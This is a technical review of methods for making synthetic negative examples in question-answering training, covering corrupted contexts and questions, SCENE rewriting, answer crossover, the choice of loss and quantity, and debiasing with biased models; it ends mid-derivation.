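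Replacing a question with another about the same passage makes a harder negative, because the topic no longer reveals the mismatch, but the answer may still be right. In a sample passage from Lai and colleagues, a girl called Alice returns a letter without paying the postage. She has already learned her fiancé Tom's news from signs he drew on the envelope. The second question is why she handed the letter back. The third is what we can know from her words, and its correct option is that Tom had told her what the signs meant before leaving. If the program replaces the third question with the second but keeps this option, the option becomes her reason for handing the letter back. Many readers would accept that answer, but the program would label it wrong.

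One result on RACE suggests that Shah and colleagues may have run the appendix version. After the new training, the model chose the right option only 12.4% of the time when every question was blank, which is half the guess rate. In the appendix version, an empty question appears in training only beside right options labelled "wrong", so the model could learn to avoid those options. Blanking the question for all four options would be less likely to push the score below the guess rate. But this is an inference from one dataset. The corresponding score was at the guess rate on QASC and above it on ARISTO.

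### Swapping contexts when every option has the same one

The other problem affects only RACE. According to the main text, a swapped context comes from another option of the same question, but all the options of a RACE question share one passage. Taken literally, this means the program replaces the passage with itself. This is harmless for a wrong triple, but a right triple is relabelled "wrong" with all three inputs unchanged, so it always becomes a mislabelled negative.

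The number of such errors would be small but not trivial. The program picks a context swap for one right triple in 30, or about 2,900 of the 87,866 training questions in each epoch and 11,700 over the four epochs with corruption. A complete and correct triple would be labeled "wrong" in 4% of its appearances. A model can learn well despite that much noise, but it would learn nothing about reading the context from these examples.

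Swapping options on RACE adds nothing new either, because replacing the right option with a wrong one while keeping the shared passage and the question produces a triple that the item already contains. Of the 2.6 triples the program picks per question, only about 1.3 would then be new, and nearly all of those would contain a blank. So if the program followed the main text, the RACE model learned mostly from missing inputs and hardly at all from swapped ones.

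Shah and colleagues may well have done something more sensible. The appendix refers only to an "incorrect context", which could include a passage from a different item. The code would show what they did and which triples got a new question, but it doesn't appear to be public. The paper gives a web address for its resources, and the publisher's record lists a PDF and a video but no code. Anyone who repeats the method on a dataset with shared passages will have to take the swapped contexts from other items. That makes nearly all the labels correct, but a model can then reject most of the negatives by their topic.

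## Making negatives harder while keeping their labels right

A context from an unrelated item is a safe negative because it is unlikely to contain the answer, but a model can reject it by topic alone. A more similar passage removes that clue but is more likely to contain the answer, which would make the negative label wrong.

Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from SQuAD, where the context is a Wikipedia paragraph and the model answers by selecting a span of it. SQuAD has no answer options, so a negative is a question that the paragraph doesn't answer, and the model should respond "no answer". Researchers make such negatives by pairing questions with random contexts, by searching for a similar context that lacks the answer, or by rewriting a few words of the question. For multiple-choice questions, they can also swap the correct answers of two questions.

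### From random pairs to small edits

*SCENE* (Fu, Godbole and Jia, 2023) makes random pairs by shuffling the questions within each training batch and dropping any that end up with their original context. In one example, a paragraph about an ancient Indian text is paired with a question about an LED from Seoul Semiconductor.

Their retrieval method keeps the question and finds a more convincing wrong context for it. It ranks every context in the training data by BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and takes the highest-ranked one that doesn't contain the text of the answer. For a question about which ancient text mentions zinc oxide, it finds a paragraph on industrial uses of zinc oxide. This paragraph fits the topic but mentions no ancient text, so a model can reject the pair by noticing that the paragraph contains nothing of the right type.

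In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) set two requirements to address these two weaknesses. An unanswerable question should be relevant to its context, and the context should contain a plausible answer of the type the question asks for. They paid people to write 53,775 such questions for SQuAD 2.0. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. Its paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible answer. Automatically generated negatives often fail the second requirement. In one earlier dataset cited in the paper, 65% of them had no plausible answer.

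Small edits to an answerable question can produce hard, correctly labelled negatives with little effort. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, replace either a word with its antonym or a name with another name of the same type from the same paragraph. For example, "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" becomes a question about the United States, which the paragraph also mentions. The paragraph still contains the original answer, so a model may wrongly give it.

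Edited questions can be easier to detect than retrieved paragraphs, however. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested models on SQuAD with different kinds of automatic negatives added. The best model's F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 83.0 with retrieved paragraphs and 89.6 with questions edited by an earlier set of rules. Those rules replaced names and numbers with similar words that need not appear in the paragraph, and their absence may have made the edits easier to detect. Some retrieved paragraphs also contained the answer in different words, which lowers the score without making the task usefully harder.

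### How SCENE rewrites and labels questions

SCENE uses a language model to rewrite questions, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of edits. Fu and colleagues start with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer. For each question, SCENE draws a number from a Beta(2,5) distribution and masks that share of the words. The share averages about 29% and exceeds half only 11% of the time, so most rewrites keep most of the question. BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, then fills the gaps.

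In the question "What are highly resistant dormant structures of certain gram-positive bacteria called?", BART replaced "resistant dormant structures" with "contagious strains", and the paragraph no longer contained an answer. But when BART changed "When did pragmatism arise?" to "Where did pragmatism arise?", the paragraph paired with that question still contained an answer. The program therefore can't label every rewritten question a negative.

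To choose a label, the program has the model answer both the original and the rewritten question. A separate paraphrase detector checks whether the two questions mean the same thing. The program then follows these rules.

| Model's answer after rewriting | Same meaning, according to the detector? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, and correct for the original | Yes or no | Keep the rewrite with the original answer |
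| Unchanged, and wrong for the original | Yes or no | Discard the rewrite |
| Changed | Yes | Discard the rewrite |
| Changed | No | Keep the rewrite with the new answer, which may be "no answer" |

Every SCENE negative comes from the last row, where the detector finds a change of meaning and the model already responds "no answer". This keeps many false labels out, but it also excludes the negatives the model has most to learn from. Suppose BART changes "palest" to "tallest" in the bean question. The context says nothing about height, but the model may still answer "the one in the cupboard". SCENE then follows the first row and keeps the question with that answer, so training reinforces the mistake.

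The procedure also needs a model that sometimes responds "no answer", and a model trained only on answerable questions rarely does. For the first 100 steps, Fu and colleagues therefore add only random or retrieved negatives. After that, the rewritten questions join in, and the full loss is

L = L(original) + λ₁ L(SCENE) + λ₂ L(random) + λ₃ L(retrieved).

Each term is the cross-entropy loss on one kind of example, averaged over the batch. Discarded rewrites contribute zero. In most runs each weight λ is 0 or 1, and λ₁ is 0 during the first 100 steps. The program rewrites and labels questions afresh for every batch, so the labels can improve as the model does. Training with retrieval and SCENE took nine hours, while ordinary training took two.

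Fu and colleagues estimate that 5% of SCENE's negatives are still answerable and another 15% are badly formed questions. The 5% figure depends on how strictly one reads the questions. In one of their randomly chosen examples, BART changed only "did" to "will" in a question about how long an amendment extended some trade agreements. The new question is labeled "no answer", although the paragraph gives the date and many readers would accept it as an answer.

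### Matching the negatives met in use

Fu and colleagues compared the kinds of synthetic negatives on SQuAD 2.0 and on ACE-whQA, a smaller test set from a different collection. ACE-whQA separates unanswerable questions by whether the context contains something of the type asked for, such as a place when the question begins with "where". The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model recognised and its F1 on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions.

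| Negatives added to SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, answerable (F1) | ACE-whQA, right type present | ACE-whQA, right type absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 91.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Random | 3.4 | 91.3 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| Random and SCENE | 40.8 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 87.3 |
| Retrieved | 43.1 | 85.5 | 68.1 | 86.9 |
| Retrieved and SCENE | 62.2 | 81.4 | 73.8 | 95.3 |

On SQuAD 2.0, random pairing barely helped, because it teaches a model to notice a mismatched topic, and people wrote the dataset's unanswerable questions to fit the topic. Retrieval raised the score to 43.1%, and adding SCENE raised it to 62.2%, compared with 81.8% for training on human-written negatives. But F1 on answerable questions fell by about ten points, because a model that has learned to respond "no answer" sometimes does so when the question has an answer.

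Random pairing did far better on BoolQ-3L, a set of yes/no questions with a third label for questions that the context doesn't answer. With random pairing alone, the model recognised 78.4% of the unanswerable questions, and adding SCENE raised this only to 81.7%.

How Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) built BoolQ-3L in *Yes, No or IDK* helps explain the difference. They paired each existing yes/no question with the passage from elsewhere in the dataset that shared the most nouns and verbs with it. When two of them checked 100 of the test negatives, one judged 43% of the passages to be unrelated to the question and the other judged 63% to be. A model that has learned only to reject unrelated passages can handle many of these negatives.

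ACE-whQA gives cleaner evidence because the comparison uses the same trained models, so the difference in recognition must come from the test questions. With random pairing, recognition was 3.4% on SQuAD 2.0, 46.3% on the ACE-whQA questions with a tempting answer, and 76.3% on those without one.

How hard the negatives should be therefore depends on the ones the system will encounter in use. If its search engine sometimes returns pages on the wrong subject, random or retrieved contexts may be enough. If it usually finds the right page but the page lacks one detail, the training data need negatives that differ from answerable questions by one detail. A developer can tell which case applies by reading a sample of the system's failures.

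Adding easy negatives to hard ones may not help. When Fu and colleagues added random pairs to retrieval and SCENE, overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 barely changed, from 71.8 to 71.7, but on ACE-whQA it dropped from 73.1 to 65.9. They consider random pairs redundant when retrieval is used, but they don't explain the drop.

The SQuAD version of SCENE changes questions, but the method can also change the text a model reads. RTE is a small set of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second text follows from the first. Fu and colleagues rewrote the first text and labeled the pair "does not follow" whenever the detector found a change of meaning. When they started with only pairs where the second text does follow, accuracy was 52.7% with no negatives added, 54.2% with random pairs, 64.3% with SCENE and 67.9% with both.

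### Negatives that are still right

Making negatives harder risks more false labels. Sulem and colleagues found that 93% to 95% of their sampled passage swaps had the correct label. Small edits are less reliable. When Gautam and colleagues had three annotators check 100 of their edited questions, only 78% were actually unanswerable. The figure was 56% for an earlier method that trained a neural network to write unanswerable questions.

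Some edited questions are wrongly labeled unanswerable because the context still answers them. A program replaced one composer with another in a question about Grieg and Dvořák, but the same sentence in the context said that all three composers used traditional music. Changing "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?" also left an answer, since the context names both parents. A question about when a game came out in North America was changed to ask about Japan, but the paragraph gave that date too. If a question asks whether more people drink coffee or tea, changing "more" to "less" reverses the answer but doesn't remove it. Simple rules prevent some of these errors. For example, Gautam and colleagues skip most yes/no and either/or questions when substituting antonyms.

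Correct labels alone don't make negatives useful. In the comparison, 91% of a third method's questions were unanswerable, but often because they were gibberish. Adding them to SQuAD 2.0's training data raised BERT's F1 from 81.2 to 82.0. Swapping names raised it to 83.6, despite the false labels and with fewer than half as many added questions.

Selecting hard examples makes labelling errors more common, because a mislabelled negative looks like a difficult one. *AGent* (2023) uses six models trained on answerable questions and random unanswerable candidates, and keeps a new candidate if at least two of them classify it as answerable. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates really are answerable, and that this rule keeps 18 of them along with 98 of the other 980. The error rate then rises from 2% to about 16%. SCENE, by contrast, accepts a negative only when the model already recognises it as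 negative, so its labels are safer but the model learns less from each example.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in training search engines. Developers use passages as negatives if they rank highly for a query but nobody has marked them as relevant, and often nobody has read them. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, attributes many false negatives to this search for harder negatives. *ARHN* (2026) describes how repeated training on a mislabelled passage pushes the model away from relevant text.

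Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find these errors. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, checked every training query, and the stronger GPT-4o rechecked the ones it flagged. In Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, GPT-4o-mini flagged 32,184 of 58,568 queries. GPT-4o confirmed that 19,199 of these, or 33% of all queries, had at least one false negative. Each query has about 98 negatives, so the share of negatives that are mislabeled is far smaller.

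They then compared three repairs on E5, a small search model, using a ranking score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.508 without repairs, 0.506 after discarding each affected query, 0.511 after discarding only the mislabelled passages, and 0.515 after relabelling those passages as relevant. For a larger model, discarding the passages lowered the score from 0.504 to 0.502, while relabelling raised it to 0.518. Relevant passages mistaken for hard negatives are also useful as positive examples, and relabelling them worked best for both models, though the differences were small.

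The survey lists other remedies, such as rescoring the negatives with a slow but accurate model, or never sampling passages that are too similar to the query. Avoiding similar passages takes less compute, but it excludes the hardest true negatives along with the false ones.

### When alteration becomes the clue

Even a correctly labelled negative can teach a model the wrong thing if the program's changes leave a trace. Fu and colleagues tested this by simplifying SCENE's labelling in several ways, shown in the first four rows below. All rows except the second include retrieved negatives.

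| Treatment of rewritten questions | SQuAD 2.0, answerable (F1) | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, overall F1 | ACE-whQA, answerable (F1) | ACE-whQA, overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all as unanswerable | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 27.5 | 62.6 |
| Mark all as unanswerable, without retrieval | 76.0 | 58.8 | 67.4 | 26.4 | 60.1 |
| Keep only those labelled "no answer" | 82.5 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
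| Use the model's labels without the filter | 74.9 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 41.6 | 68.1 |
| Full SCENE | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 73.1 |

Marking every rewrite unanswerable gave the best recognition of unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0, but on ACE-whQA, F1 on answerable questions fell to 27.5, less than half the score of full SCENE. Many rewrites still had an answer, so the false labels probably taught the model to respond "no answer" too readily.

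Dropping the filter had a similar but milder effect. The model predicted "no answer" more often on answerable questions and correctly did so on slightly more of the unanswerable ones. The filter discards a rewrite if the detector classifies it as the same question but the model's answer changes. The lower scores without the filter suggest that many of those changes were mistaken switches to "no answer".

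Keeping only the rewrites labelled "no answer" lowered recognition of unanswerable questions from 62.2% to 59.0%, even though the negatives came from the same rules as in full SCENE and only the rewritten questions that still had answers were removed. Fu and colleagues suggest that if all rewritten questions are unanswerable, the model can learn to detect rewriting. Including rewritten questions that still have answers makes rewriting a less reliable cue.

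Suppose a model trains on 100 original questions and 100 rewrites. If every rewrite is a negative, the rule "rewritten means unanswerable" labels all 200 correctly, and the model can reduce its loss to zero without comparing the question with the context. If 40 of the rewrites still have answers, the rule labels only 60 of the rewrites correctly. A model that only detects rewriting then has an average loss of at least 0.34, and it has to use the context to do better. The rule is also useless on SQuAD 2.0, because people wrote its unanswerable questions, so they contain no signs of BART's rewriting.

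This explanation also fits the second row. Retrieved negatives contain unaltered questions, so removing them makes alteration a more reliable sign of a negative. Recognition fell from 70.8% to 58.8%. The first row fits less well, since all its rewrites are negatives too, yet it has the highest recognition score. That model may have preferred "no answer" in general. The explanation also rests partly on a difference of 3.2 points, and Fu and colleagues don't report how much the simplified variants vary between runs. A more direct test would be to paraphrase answerable questions with BART and count how often each model then responds "no answer".

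Image-caption benchmarks provide stronger evidence that careless negatives leave clues. They often ask a model to choose between a true caption and one with a small change. *SugarCrepe* (2023) found that many of the changed captions were nonsensical or ungrammatical. Without seeing the images, a common-sense model and a grammar checker outperformed leading image-and-text models on nearly all of these benchmarks.

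Later work on captions tries to make the altered text look ordinary. *HNC* (2026) applies the same filters to true and false captions, and chooses replacement words about as often as they occur in true captions. If "chair" were a common replacement but rare in true captions, a model could use the word alone to identify negatives. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes such clues by replacing one element with another of the same type and requiring the result to be fluent and plausible. To keep the label correct, it also checks that the replacement appears nowhere in a structured description of the image.

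Variety matters too, because a model can learn the habits of the person or program making the edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that models trained on examples edited by people did not generalise well to kinds of edit missing from the training data. For sentence pairs, the edits also strengthened existing links between labels and negation or word overlap. Only 4% of SCENE's negatives use negation or antonyms, compared with 29% in SQuAD 2.0, because nobody tuned BART to make such changes.

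The procedure of Shah and colleagues is open to this shortcut because it labels all altered triples "wrong". One possible repair is to include altered triples that are still right. For example, a program that rewords contexts to make negatives could also pair the cupboard option with a reworded note that says no light reached the plant. Back-translation doesn't weaken a pairwise correlation by itself, but it could produce altered triples that are still right. A blank context can't be repaired this way if the task requires the context to support the answer.

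### Exchanging true answers

The crossover method of Huang and colleagues takes two questions and replaces the wrong choice in each with the right choice from the other, without altering the text of any option. The bean question and the earlier question about bees, for example, give two new training items.

| Question | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which plant was palest at the end? | The one in the cupboard | Nectar |
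| What do bees collect from flowers? | Nectar | The one in the cupboard |

Each choice appears twice, once as right and once as wrong, so a model given only the choice has no better than a 50% chance of labelling it correctly, even if it memorises all of them. Any feature of a choice, such as its length or the presence of "nectar", is also equally common among right and wrong choices. If 1,000 questions form 500 pairs, the crossover items contain 1,000 distinct choices, each labelled "right" once and "wrong" once, for a total of 2,000 labelled choices.

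This exact balance requires a two-way exchange, which Huang and colleagues show in their diagram. In their text, they describe taking the replacement from a randomly sampled question, which balances the labels only on average. If the draws are independent, about 37% of the right choices never appear as wrong ones, while others appear as wrong several times. A model that memorised the choices could then label about 68% of the examples correctly. General features of style would still reveal almost nothing about the label, so the difference matters mainly for small datasets that a model can memorise.

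Keeping the original questions in the training data also weakens the balance. Each originally right choice is then labelled right twice and wrong once, while each originally wrong choice is labelled wrong once. A model that memorises which choices were originally right can therefore get three out of four labels correct, compared with all of them before crossover.

Mislabelled negatives should be rare, since an answer to one question seldom fits another. The exceptions are vague choices such as "She had a great time", one of Huang and colleagues' examples, which could end many stories. Even then, the label is correct as long as the original ending fits better, because the model chooses between the two endings rather than judging each one separately.

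As in the crossover test, a model can often reject the borrowed choice by its topic. Pairing questions on similar subjects would make that choice harder to reject. Such items could look like Balepur and Rudinger's pairs, in which "the sun" and "rain" are each right for one question and wrong for the other. But closer subjects would again make the borrowed answer more likely to be right too, so these pairs would need checking.

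Huang and colleagues' mutation method swaps two neighbouring words. When the wrong choice is a scrambled copy of the right one, its faulty grammar is a clue to the label, though they see the resulting grammar practice as a benefit. Scrambling both the right and the wrong choice makes alteration a poor guide to the label, much as answerable rewrites do in SCENE, but it also brings back the original wrong choice, along with any wording that marks it as wrong. Crossover removes that wording clue, which is one reason to combine the two methods, as Huang and colleagues also did.

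## Choosing the loss and the number of negatives

A developer has to choose how many negatives to use and a loss, which determines how the model's errors on them count. The choice of loss comes first because the usual loss for multiple-choice questions doesn't work when the right option has been corrupted.

### Scoring the options together or separately

The usual loss compares the options of one question. The model gives each triple i a score sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the k scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

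pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right option. Shah and colleagues trained their ordinary RoBERTa models this way. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the cupboard triple scores 2 and the other three score 0, its probability is 71%, the same as if it scored −8 and the others scored −10.

Suppose the program blanks the cupboard note and labels that triple "wrong". All four triples are then wrong, so the correct probabilities are all 0, which softmax can't produce. With these zeros as targets, the loss is zero whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing from the question. Keeping the cupboard as the target would teach the model to choose it without its context, which the negative is meant to prevent. Softmax can produce a target of 25% for each option, but that would mean the options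 are equally good, not that they are all wrong. At the 2020 rates, the problem affects one question in five.

Shah and colleagues therefore turn each question into k separate right-or-wrong decisions. Each triple gets its own probability of being right, usually pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ)), and the loss for a question is

L = −Σ ln pᵢ (over right triples) − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ) (over wrong triples).

If a question has no right triple, the first sum is empty and the rest still works.

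They also made the change because, under softmax, the model only has to tell the right option from the others, so what it learns depends on how hard the others are to rule out. Suppose the cupboard triple scores 0 and the other three score −5. Softmax gives the cupboard triple 98%, for a loss of 0.02, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. Scored separately, the cupboard triple gets only 50%, for a loss of 0.69, and training continues until the triple scores high on its own.

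Separate scoring also discards useful information, because some answers are right only in comparison with the others. The plant on the shelf would be the palest if the cupboard were not an option. With softmax, the model can give the shelf a fairly high score as long as the cupboard's is higher. With separate scoring, the model has to score the shelf below a fixed threshold and the cupboard above it, even though neither triple mentions the other plant. The next section reports the effect of this change of loss without any negatives.

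### Comparing an example with its near copies

A third kind of loss also compares examples, but closely related ones. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) train on small groups of similar questions and answers, which they call instance bundles. One bundle contains a question about which of two plant genera has more species. A program changes "more" to "less", so the other genus becomes the right answer.

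Their method is called contrastive estimation. Let ψ(q, a) be the probability that the model gives to answer a for question q and its passage. One version compares the answers in a bundle, and another compares the questions:

L(answers) = −ln [ψ(q, a) / Σ ψ(q, a′)], summed over the answers a′ in the bundle

L(questions) = −ln [ψ(q, a) / Σ ψ(q′, a)], summed over the questions q′ in the bundle

Suppose a bean bundle contains the questions "Which plant was palest?" and "Which plant was greenest?" A model that ignores the question gives "cupboard" the same probability after both. The fraction in the second formula is then one half, and the loss stays at 0.69 until the model uses the question. A bundle with a dark cupboard and a lit one would penalize ignoring the context in the same way, though Dua and colleagues didn't build bundles of that kind.

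Contrastive estimation works badly alone because it teaches the model nothing about answers outside the bundle. Dua and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary loss first, then continue training on the sum of the ordinary and contrastive losses. They tested this on comparison questions from HotpotQA, a reading dataset, and on ROPES, which already contains pairs of nearly identical questions. The table gives F1 for HotpotQA, the percentage of bundles with every question right, and the percentage of exact answers for ROPES.

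| Training | HotpotQA comparisons, F1 | HotpotQA bundles all right | ROPES, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 77.9 | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary loss, generated questions added | 80.7 | 76.7 | not applicable |
| Unlikelihood | 82.3 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| Contrastive, comparing answers | 83.2 | 85.7 | 71.3 |
| Contrastive, comparing questions | 84.3 | 87.3 | 75.5 |

Unlikelihood training adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss for each wrong answer, so it lowers each one's probability separately, much as the right-or-wrong loss does. It uses the same wrong answers as the contrastive loss that compares answers, so the gap of one to two points between the two methods is a fair estimate of what the comparison adds. Comparing questions helped more, especially on ROPES, though the total gain over ordinary training on the official ROPES test set was only 3.8 points, from 56.7% to 60.5%.

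The method depends on finding close alternatives. On Quoref, another reading dataset, Dua and colleagues had no close question pairs, so they sampled wrong answers from the model instead. Most were ungrammatical variants of the model's top answer, and F1 rose only from 84.8 to 85.0.

Synthetic negatives could supply the alternatives if each bundle contained the intact cupboard triple and its corrupted copies. Softmax would then have a valid target, the intact triple. The model would only have to score that triple above the copies, so a partly correct copy would do less harm. But the model could still recognise the copies by their blanks.

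### How much the 2020 rates weaken a pair

In any one epoch, the procedure of Shah and colleagues leaves a right triple intact with probability 0.8, or 12/15. It corrupts the context, the question or the option with probability 1/15 each. The pair "palest" and "cupboard" from that triple therefore appears with the label "right" 12 times for every time it appears with a corrupted context and the label "wrong". The same is true of the other two pairs, so any two correct inputs still go with a "right" label 12 times in 13, or 92% of the time. (RACE is an exception for the context and question, which all four options share.)

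A model that ignores the context can now get its average loss on this pair no lower than 0.27, compared with zero without corruption. That minimum would be 0.69 if the two labels were equally common, so the incentive to read the context is still fairly weak. Half of the corrupted contexts are also blank, so the pair is right in 24 of every 25 triples that do contain a context.

If the program corrupts a fraction c of the right triples and divides the corruption equally among the three inputs, a pair is right in this share of its appearances:

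(1 − c) / (1 − c + c/3)

This equals one half when c is three quarters. Each intact triple then needs three corrupted copies, one for each input. A single copy isn't enough, because a copy with a corrupted context doesn't address the link between the context and the question.

Training time depends on how the program adds the copies. In ARISTO, which has mostly four-option questions, one epoch took 40 minutes. If the program corrupts triples in place, a right triple stays intact in only one epoch out of four. Showing it intact four times, as ordinary training does, would take 16 epochs, or nearly 11 hours. If the program instead adds three copies to the original four triples, each epoch would take about 70 minutes, and four epochs would take under five hours, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for the five epochs of the 2020 procedure.

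Adding corrupted copies also adds false labels. Suppose 5% of the corrupted copies are still right. At the 2020 rates, about 1% of the triples that are really right would be labeled "wrong". With three copies for each intact triple, 13% would be. A developer could avoid the extra computing by multiplying the loss on each corrupted copy of a right triple by 12, but each false label would then count 12 times and do the same damage.

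Full balance can also hurt ordinary accuracy, because the usual pairs help the model answer test questions from the same source. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows, for a linear model with more features than training examples, that removing a feature can lower accuracy even when the remaining features fully determine the answer. Balancing is milder than removal, because the pair is still available to the model.

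The training also doesn't remove the question-option pair from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, varying the strength of the link between a feature and the label. When the feature was irrelevant to the label, weakening the link made the feature harder to recover from the network's internal representation. When the feature was necessary, it remained easy to recover even with no link. The question and the option are necessary in this sense, so a developer can't judge the training by checking whether the model still represents the pair.

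### What controlled studies found about quantity

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) used an artificial task to test how the number of added examples matters. A small network read ten numbers and had to detect a pattern, such as two equal neighbours. In the 200,000 starting examples, the number 2 appeared exactly when the pattern did, so the network could classify them all by looking for a 2. The researchers then added 0 to 100,000 examples with a 2 but no pattern, and 0 to 100,000 with the pattern but no 2.

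Synthetic negatives are like the examples with only the shortcut, because the usual pair appears without support and is labeled "wrong". In an example with only the pattern, an unusual answer would be right. For instance, the cupboard might be lit by a lamp, making the plant on the windowsill the palest. Blanking and swapping can't produce examples with only the pattern.

In the experiment, more shortcut-only examples made the network better at rejecting a 2 without the pattern, but had no significant effect on how well it recognised the pattern without a 2. For the hardest pattern, with at most ten pattern-only examples in training, no number of shortcut-only examples reduced the errors on pattern-only tests. When pattern-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only ones sometimes made things worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that the data was enough to move the network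 off the simple shortcut but not enough to teach it the pattern, so it learned other shortcuts.

The difficulty of the pattern mattered as much as the number of examples. For the easiest pattern, whether the sequence contains a 1, the network learned the right rule even with 10,000 examples with both features for every example with only the shortcut. For the hardest pattern, equal numbers of the two kinds of example made the network drop the shortcut, but it still didn't use the pattern reliably.

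Evaluating synthetic negatives with blank contexts tests only for shortcuts, so a model can improve on the test without getting better at reading. Questions where the context makes an unusual answer right would show whether it reads better. Higher scores on another dataset don't prove this either. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models trained directly on other datasets still relied on shortcuts more than people do, so a model can score well on another dataset by learning shortcuts that work on both.

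Jha and colleagues used a small network with no pretraining, and tested only one shortcut and one pattern. They couldn't say whether the number of counterexamples or their proportion matters. Tu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with pretrained models, which learned from the 727 contrary pairs even though these made up under 0.2% of the training data. On the test that exposes the word-overlap rule, BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance, while the largest RoBERTa model reached 77.1%.

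But a small number was not always enough. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases, using 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only 247 pairs had the same words but different meanings. On a test made of such pairs, the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as models without pretraining. Training BERT on related sentence-pair tasks at the same time raised its score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 of these 247 pairs from the Quora data, the score fell to 38.2%, so the extra tasks had mainly helped BERT learn from those few pairs.

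Rare examples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on the word-overlap test kept rising until around the tenth. Shah and colleagues trained for five epochs, which may be enough because their negatives are much more common than the contrary pairs in Tu and colleagues' data. But a developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off could stop too early.

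Later work suggests why the two studies differ. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) build on a follow-up by Lovering, Jha and others. That follow-up found that fine-tuned models rely on whichever feature is easier to extract after pretraining, even if it predicts the label less well. Pretraining can make a difficult pattern easier to extract, so the model needs fewer counterexamples.

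Cruz and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early language model. They rewarded it for continuing a film review positively when a target feature was present and negatively when it was absent. For three target features of increasing difficulty, the shortcut had to appear without the target feature in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples before the model learned to disregard it. At those rates, the shortcut was right in 98%, 90% and 33% of its appearances. At the 2020 rates, a pair is right 92% of the time, which would have been low enough for the easiest of the three features but perhaps not for the other two. The tasks are very different, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

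For the hardest feature, a high proportion of counterexamples also sharply reduced GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features, possibly because the model had learned to act as if the target feature were never present. Too many negatives could have the same effect on a question-answering model.

### Learning from corrupted inputs without calling them wrong

Corrupted inputs can also be used with their original labels. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) remove the information the task requires from the inputs, then train a deliberately biased model on what remains. If this model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using shortcuts. Its predictions then guide the training of a second model on the full inputs.

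One way to do this is to give each example the loss

−(1 − b)^γ ln p,

where b is the biased model's probability for the true label, p is the main model's, and γ is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. In the original bean data, a biased model that sees only the question and option gives 96% to the label its rule favours. With γ = 1, the 192 triples that fit the rule each get a weight of 0.04, for a total of 7.7. The eight exceptions each get 0.96, which also comes to 7.7. The rule is now right for exactly half of the weighted data, with no new examples. But eight triples supply half of the training signal, and if there were no exceptions, the biased model could become certain and every weight would fall to zero.

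Another way is to multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, rescale the products so that they add up to 1, and train on the result. When the biased model gives the true label a probability of 96%, improving the main model's prediction barely lowers the loss, so the main model learns mostly from examples that the biased model predicts poorly. The formula in Puli and colleagues' appendix omits the rescaling, but without it the biased model would have no effect on the main one. After training, the main model is used alone.

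Puli and colleagues compared two corruptions on sentence pairs, using the word-overlap test. BERT scored 63.6% after ordinary training. With the weighted loss, it scored 65.2% when the biased model received no first sentence, and 68.4% when it received both sentences with their words shuffled in groups of three. Blanking the first sentence helped less because it removes the overlap between the sentences, so the biased model can't learn the overlap rule. A biased model can expose only the shortcuts that survive the corruption. For a task with three inputs, a developer would therefore need to blank each input in turn.

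The researchers used 1,000 examples similar to the test to choose the size of the shuffled groups, so they needed some knowledge of the fault. They also prove that some knowledge beyond the training data is necessary. Suppose two features each agree with the label 90% of the time in training, but only one will keep doing so elsewhere. The training data look the same in either case, so no learning method can tell from them alone which feature it is. For synthetic negatives, the extra knowledge is that a right answer needs all three inputs.

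Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, had earlier used swapped contexts with their original labels. In a sentence-pair task, the premise P is the first sentence, the hypothesis H is the second, and y is the label. Instead of predicting y from P and H, they start from the harder problem of predicting P from H and y, which no model can solve by ignoring P. By the rules of probability,

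ln p(P | H, y) = ln p(y | P, H) − ln p(y | H) + ln p(P | H).

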